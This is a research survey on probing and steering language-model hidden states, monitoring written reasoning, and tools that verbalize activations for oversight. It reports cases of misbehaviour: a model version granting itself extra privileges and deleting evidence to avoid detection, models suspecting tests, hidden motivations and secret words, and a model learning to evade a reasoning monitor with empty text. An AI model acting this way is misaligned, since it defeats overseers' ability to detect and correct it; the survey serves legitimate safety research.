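Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three models, using the concepts of truthfulness and positive sentiment. They set the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference in averages as the direction that detected best was. However, an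 intermediate direction sometimes steered sentiment more strongly than the plain difference did.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured which small changes to a hidden state affect the output. In four models, the output was sensitive mainly to 23–47 of several thousand directions, and these varied with the context. Probes confined to such directions steered 17–118% better than ordinary probes, with only a 3% loss in detection accuracy.

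The context also limits what a push can achieve. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. In some contexts, pushing along a concept's direction made that concept less likely. A push towards "option B" may therefore do little in the middle of an argument, where "B" isn't a plausible next token. The same limit may explain why replacing a state at the end of the prompt barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's preference in the car-wash experiment.

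A better direction isn't always enough, however. Liu tried differences in averages as well as probe weights, and neither reliably corrected the model's answers.

### Pushing a state outside its normal range

Pushing a hidden state hard can make it unlike any that the later layers normally process. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors with the change that occurs naturally when a model switches tasks. In the two settings it examined, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of natural length had little effect. Successful steering therefore didn't recreate the state the model would have had when doing the other task.

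*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost never exactly matches a state that some prompt could produce. Because the proof concerns exact equality, it applies even to a push too small to matter. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides more useful evidence. It found that unsteered states lay along a curve, and that pushing in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended ones, while following the curve kept them closer.

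A model may also overcome steering partway through a response. In a demonstration from *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability while being steered towards the topic of body positions. It began with off-topic text, then corrected itself and returned to the question. The correction improved the answer here, but it would be a failure if the steering were meant to enforce a constraint.

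### Can a program predict whether steering will work?

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. They counted an attempt as successful if the response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Of 1.4 million attempts, 11–23% succeeded, depending on the model and method. The rate is low partly because they tried up to 45 steering strengths for each direction, many of them too weak or too strong. But the strength that worked also differed considerably between concepts, so no single strength would have been reliable.

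Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether a push would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares steered and unsteered hidden states at several layers and at four of the first six tokens. They report macro-F1, the average of a score for each outcome that both misses and false alarms lower. A perfect classifier scores 1. When they steered with differences in averages, the classifier scored about 0.80 on concepts in the training data and 0.72 on new ones. When they steered with probe directions, it scored 0.68–0.74 on concepts in the training data and 0.65–0.69 on new ones.

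Part of the classifier's task is easy because it also receives the steering strength, and weak steering tends to do too little while strong steering does too much. Success was the hardest outcome to recognize, and the classifier mistook it for steering that was too weak in 20–37% of cases. The classifier is still useful for choosing which strengths to try first. A search guided by it succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. The search still needs a judge to recognize success, which here means only that the concept appears, whether or not the answer is right.

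Forecasting steering success with the logit lens, which decodes words from a middle layer, takes less compute. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), how well the lens could decode a concept predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 across concepts. However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that steering often succeeded on tasks where the lens couldn't decode the correct answer at any middle layer, so a negative result from the lens doesn't rule out steering.

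### Text unlike the training data

*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The best probe's average AUC was 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on new examples from datasets used in training. Accuracy at a fixed threshold was much less stable, with a standard deviation of 25–30 percentage points across the held-out datasets, compared with about 1 point in ordinary cross-validation. A program that acts at a fixed threshold could therefore work well on one kind of text and badly on another, despite a high average AUC.

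When a probe fails on new data, the hidden states often still contain information about correctness. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the relationship between the hidden states and correctness had changed. The problem was worst for long answers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that new data can also contain less information about the label, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the probe got worse.

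Changing the sampling temperature can change how hidden states relate to correctness. Liu computed the direction from wrong to correct answers from text sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and again at 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.41 at the layers that worked best. This difference probably explains much of the drop in the correctness probe's AUC from 0.72 on held-out training questions, sampled at 0.8, to 0.61 on the test questions, sampled at 0.1.

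A commitment probe also has to work in the middle of a text. Liu steered a model only when a probe predicted a wrong answer, but had trained the probe on the last tokens of finished responses. When applied throughout the response, the probe put the chance of a correct answer below 50% at 93% of tokens, although the model got 60% of these questions right. The probe therefore triggered steering almost all the time. The four probe-triggered versions changed accuracy by −3.0 to +2.7 points on 300 questions, and none of these changes was statistically clear.

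The Gemini probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also perform worse on long texts and multi-turn conversations. Changing the model is another risk. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that steering along a probe's direction controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-trained model but didn't carry over cleanly to a related model trained to reason.

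### Selecting the probe's mistakes

When a program picks the output with the highest score, it favours outputs that the probe overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

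The score is fairly accurate for the two common outputs but slightly too high for C, which is rare and bad. Suppose a program samples *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The average quality is 0.74 for one sample and 0.84 for five, because five samples usually include A. It falls to 0.81 with ten samples and to 0.47 with a hundred, because C is among the hundred candidates 87% of the time.

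Liu's results are consistent with a mild version of this. The table compares accuracy on the medical questions when a probe picks one of several answers and when a majority vote does.

| Answers sampled | Picked by the probe | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 72.7% |

The probe stops helping after a few samples, while the vote keeps improving. The differences are small, so this is only suggestive. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, choosing answers with an error probe was no better than choosing at random, although 88–91% of problems had at least one correct answer among the twelve sampled. That probe may mostly have detected how hard each problem was.

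Moving the hidden state until the probe gives an acceptable score makes the same problem worse, because the program isn't limited to states that the model produces by itself. LiSeCo, for example, always kept the probe scores within its limit, but not the share of toxic texts.

### A hundred checks per text

A probe that runs after every sentence has many chances to be wrong. If it gives a false alarm on 1% of sentences and its errors are independent, the probability that a 100-sentence text has no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The program therefore wrongly interrupts about 63% of such texts.

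A common remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row before interrupting. The probability that two given neighbouring sentences both give false alarms is 0.01² = 0.0001. A text of 100 sentences has 99 such pairs, so the program wrongly interrupts only about 1% of texts.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because neighbouring hidden states reflect nearly the same text. Suppose that half of all false alarms are followed immediately by another, while the overall rate stays at 1%. Stopping at a single alarm then interrupts 40% of texts, and stopping only after two in a row interrupts 22%. Requiring two alarms therefore roughly halves the false interruptions, whereas it would almost eliminate them if the errors were independent.

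Calibrating each score doesn't solve this either. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that a score can be a correct probability at every step without limiting how often a successful run triggers an alarm. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies systems that generate images in many steps, proves that two ways of setting the threshold do limit this:

- Divide the permitted rate by the number of checks. To wrongly interrupt at most 5% of texts with 100 checks each, the probe may give a false alarm on only 0.05% of sentences.
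- Record the highest score that each harmless text reaches, and set the threshold so that only about 5% of these maxima exceed it. This accounts for correlated errors automatically.

Both proofs require new texts to resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

*CURA* (2026) describes a third way, for agents that operate a computer. One version of its alarm keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by a factor chosen so that the score doesn't grow on average during successful runs. The probability that the score ever reaches 10 in a successful run is then at most 10%, however long the run. In practice, 9.7% of successful runs triggered the alarm.

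Lowering the limit on false alarms causes the alarm to miss more failures. In held-out tests, a simpler version of CURA's alarm with a fixed threshold caught 41% of failures at the same 10% limit and 24% at a 5% limit.

### Holding the model to a wrong answer

A constraint based on the model's commitment changes the answer only when the model would otherwise have given a different one. If a probe correctly predicts the model's final answer on 97 of 100 questions, enforcing its predictions changes only the other three answers. Enforcement therefore helps only if the probe's predictions are right more often than the model's final answers on those three questions, and the probe's overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

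Constraining a model to an answer it seems to have committed to may do harm, since models often correct themselves. In tests by Mo and colleagues, an answer that a model gave three times in a row when forced to answer was right much less often than its final answer. Holding the model to the repeated answer would have blocked far more good changes than bad ones. A commitment probe trained on better labels would do less damage, but constraining by it would still block any correction that comes after the probe fires.

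Agents face a similar risk, because an early misreading can shape every later search and action. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a Llama 3.1 70B agent with a search tool answer 100 questions ten times each. The more similar the agent's hidden states were across the ten runs at the fourth step, the less the runs differed in their number of steps (r = −0.35). From three unfinished runs per question, a monitor could distinguish the most stable fifth of questions from the least stable fifth with an AUC of 0.81. This test excluded the middle three-fifths, where the distinction is harder.

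The monitor detects that the agent has settled into a pattern, but not whether the pattern is right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, with no clear difference between the groups. On hard questions, similarity didn't predict stability either. Much of the signal also came from the documents the agent had found. The similarity of these documents across runs predicted stability better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63).

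At the third step, Mehta and Datta also told the agent to commit to one strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but not clearly less than with no added instruction. Accuracy didn't improve. They advise against general use of the instruction because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation, although they didn't observe the agent rejecting a correction. They also recommend a separate check of correctness before a program acts on the monitor.

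Such a check can be hard to get. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), agents committed prematurely in 11% of 540 simulated customer-service conversations. The rate was 19% in airline conversations and under 1% in retail ones. Judges based on models similar to GPT-4.1 passed 9 to 11 of the 11 cases that people had confirmed as premature.

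## What do probes add to reading the model's written reasoning?

Even if a probe isn't used to control the model, a person or program overseeing the model could use it to detect a decision that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. The probe gives a reading at every token, and this reading doesn't depend on how the model describes what it is doing.

A probe predicts only what its training labels cover. It might estimate a 97% chance of a tool call without indicating why the model would make the call. Someone who reads the written reasoning can look for anything, including reasons. A probe also needs the model's hidden states, which usually requires access to the weights, and many companies offer their models only through an online service. A probe is therefore worth adding only where the written reasoning leaves out something important.

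### Reasoning that leaves no trace in the text

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models can do useful work without writing it down. They gave 13 large models 1,000 problems per task and made them answer immediately. The tasks included multiplying four-digit numbers and doing arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. In one version, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. This *filler* is the same for every problem, so it gives no information about the solution, but the model computes hidden states for every extra token.

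The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The researchers couldn't insert the filler numbers into its replies, so the model had to write them itself. The stated margin of error suggests that at most about 300 of the 1,000 replies counted.

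In a second experiment, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model did this for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and it multiplied as accurately as before in the other cases. Filler added only about one percentage point for two harder rules, about remainders after division by 3 and 7. Baherwani and colleagues describe the model as computing a property of an answer it hasn't produced yet. But a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model could follow the first rule by checking the last digit of each factor.

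A probe might detect such work. In Qwen3-235B, a linear probe on the average hidden state of the filler could predict the answer to a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code. The probe did better when the filler was a list of animals, which helped the model a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. However, filler sometimes raised accuracy on multiplication even when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question. That gain can't come from extra work on the problem, so some of filler's effect may not be hidden reasoning.

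### Why hard problems still need the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for monitoring text on how a model computes. Each hidden state depends only on states from the layer below, for the same token and earlier ones. If each step of reasoning needs the result of the previous step, the chain must therefore move up through the layers, and in a 32-layer model it ends after 32 layers. To continue, the model must write a token, which it then reads in at the first layer. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text.

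Filler tokens don't remove this limit. A hundred of them give a 32-layer model 3,200 more hidden states to work with in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps, because fixed tokens can't carry a result back to the first layer. The filler results are therefore compatible with the argument, and the gains from filler were small compared with those from written reasoning.

The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, but so far they usually can. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models have written sentences such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. They warn that reasoning could become unreadable if training rewards only results, or if developers adopt models that reason in hidden states. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in an invented vocabulary, so its reasoning still passes through tokens, but a person can't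 simply read them. The model matched ordinary written reasoning on three benchmarks while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

It is also unclear how hard a problem must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. On the arithmetic task, without reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 answered 23.2% of problems correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 99.8%. If the service did switch off GPT-5.5's reasoning, GPT-5.5 no longer needs written reasoning for these problems. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

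*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful reasoning texts are by having a language model grade them on two criteria. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But a clear, complete justification for an answer the model had already settled on would also score high, and the reasoning that Boppana and colleagues call performative could be such a justification.

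The measure also doesn't test models that try to evade a monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who rely on text monitoring must also show that their models can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Some researchers have tried to overcome the probe's fixed question by training language models to read hidden states. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a reader model receives another model's hidden states together with a question in plain words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general readers on about a million examples of three kinds:

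- questions about the instructions a model was following, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose states the reader receives

The reader, called an activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the program adds one of the other model's hidden states, v, to each placeholder's own state, h:

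h′ = h + |h| (v / |v|)

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the reader can use states from different layers. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU hours.

Oracles can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. Some models had learned to hint at a secret word, and when researchers asked them for it directly, an oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read hidden states. On the secret-instruction task of Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle scored 59%, and the best earlier method that read hidden states scored 52%. The best method that doesn't read hidden states scored higher than the oracle on that task, but oracles matched or beat methods that don't read hidden states on the study's other two secret-keeping tasks.

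Oracles also tend to answer when they have little information, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test of published oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Another group reduced invented answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those that enough samples agreed on.

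The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hidden state without needing a question about it. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state h into a written description. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description alone back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a high cosine similarity between h and ĥ. The idea is that if the state can be rebuilt from the description, the description must contain much of the state's information.

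### A true readout or a plausible guess?

A reader model could recover the original text from the hidden states and then answer from general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama 3.1 8B reader with LatentQA training averaged 64% accuracy. The same model without that training also scored 64% when given the text instead of the hidden states. These questions can't show that a reader model learns anything from hidden states beyond what the text contains.

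They then trained a model on biographies of invented people and gave readers its hidden states. The readers got every question about these people wrong. In the reverse test, the reader had learned such biographies and the model under study hadn't. A faithful reader should have failed, since the model had never learned the answers. But the LatentQA reader was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, while guessing among at most ten options would be right at least 10% of the time. At least some of its answers must have come from its own knowledge.

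The later activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with invented people and real foods, sports and drinks. They answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained readers of the open models. The oracles do get some information from the hidden states, but much less than their fluent answers suggest.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an autoencoder's description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by checking which of two descriptions the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the real state. The state's own description gave the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with a description of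 a state from another conversation, but in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons with a copy of itself that had one claim made false. The standard error on the second result was 6.7 points, so it is not clearly better than chance. The test also treats the original description as true, and any errors in it would pull the result towards 50%.

More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. In a short final phase, they also rewarded claims that a judge could confirm from the text, which made the descriptions more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking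 Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead trained the verbalizer against the whole range of hidden states that would fit a description, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

### What have these readers told overseers?

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's hidden states suggested in 16% of cases that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

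If these readings are right, the hidden states contained a suspicion of being tested that a reader of the text would have missed. But nobody knows how often the model actually had this suspicion. Benchmark problems read differently from ordinary conversations, so a verbalizer that partly recovers the text could add "this looks like a test" by itself. The low rate of such readings in ordinary conversations doesn't rule out this explanation.

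Bazzani and Mossing describe two further cases from Anthropic's audits. In the first, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. These actions were visible without the autoencoder, but its descriptions suggested that the motive for removing the evidence was to avoid detection. In the second, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions mentioned a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than trusting single claims, and tries to confirm them with other methods.

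Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. The autoencoder raised the auditor's success rate from under 3% to 12–15%.

For predicting ordinary behaviour, the text alone has been as useful as the text plus tools that read hidden states. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected replies and tested which changes to the prompt prevented them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the parameters a and b reduced this to 1 of 30. A predictor then judged whether such a change would alter the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

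None of these tools improved the predictions made by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

These predictors were much stronger than the models under study, which favors the text in this comparison. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that Opus 4.8 could infer an essay writer's native language from the text far better than the small Qwen3-8B could. Qwen3-8B improved when it received descriptions of its own hidden states, but a stronger reader didn't need them. The advantage of reading the text may shrink when the model under study is as capable as its overseer. The results also concern general-purpose readers, so a probe trained for one question could still add information.

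### What does it cost to run a probe?

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) compares three kinds of probe. The simplest is a small neural network that reads a single vector. MultiMax, from the work on Gemini probes, scores every token in ten ways and adds up the highest score from each way. The third reuses a small extra layer that many recent models have for *speculative decoding*, in which this layer drafts the next tokens and the full model checks them. The probe feeds the layer a trained vector in place of the next token and applies a linear classifier to the output.

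In one test, the probes had to detect personal information inserted into long documents. The single-vector probe was right on 72 of 100 documents, and the other two were right on all 100. Zhang and colleagues call the single-vector probe a last-token probe, but they describe its input as an average over all tokens, so the result shows that averaging can hide a short passage.

Their other tests do use the last token. The last-token probe on Qwen3.5-27B was 81.7% accurate at detecting whether a user's request contradicts the system prompt, compared with 93.5% for MultiMax and 91.3% for the speculative probe. GPT-5.4-mini, which read only the text and had no training examples, scored 80.3%. But the last-token probe was nearly as good as the others at detecting reasoning that keeps returning to the same points, at 88.5% compared with 89.5% and 90.5%.

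Zhang and colleagues also give formulas for how much computation the probes need. By these formulas, one reading of a 2,000-token text takes roughly 7 million multiplications for the single-vector probe, 20 million for the speculative probe and 717 million for MultiMax, ignoring constant factors. The model needs about 27 billion multiplications per token, or 54 trillion in total, so even MultiMax adds only about 0.001%.

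The order changes if an overseer wants a reading at every token. MultiMax only scores each new token and updates its maxima, so its total stays at 717 million. The speculative probe must run again each time, which adds up to about 33 billion, still under 0.1% of the model's own computation.

Tools that describe hidden states in sentences need far more computation than probes. An autoencoder of this kind generates hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. At 300 tokens per state, describing every token of a 2,000-token text would take 600,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing averages over several tokens. This helped reveal passages in which a model had made something up, as long as the averaged span wasn't longer than the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

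### Guiding and inspecting with the same probe

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less informative, because the model may learn to produce hidden states that score well without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about autoencoders, that rewarding harmless-looking descriptions would make them less useful for audits.

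The same problem affects written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B answer two questions in one reply and penalized it when a monitor found it working on the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model learned to write empty text in the first part, which left the monitor no reasoning to detect, and still got 96.5% of the second questions right. Replacing the first part with a single random token didn't lower its accuracy, so the empty text wasn't hiding any reasoning.

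A developer who uses a probe to reward, select or steer outputs should therefore inspect the model with a different tool. A second probe with the same labels and layer would probably share the first one's mistakes, so it should at least be trained on different examples. The developer should also avoid using the second probe's readings to choose between trained versions of the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that repeatedly fixing training in response to a monitor's output can favour models that evade the monitor, even if that output never enters the reward.
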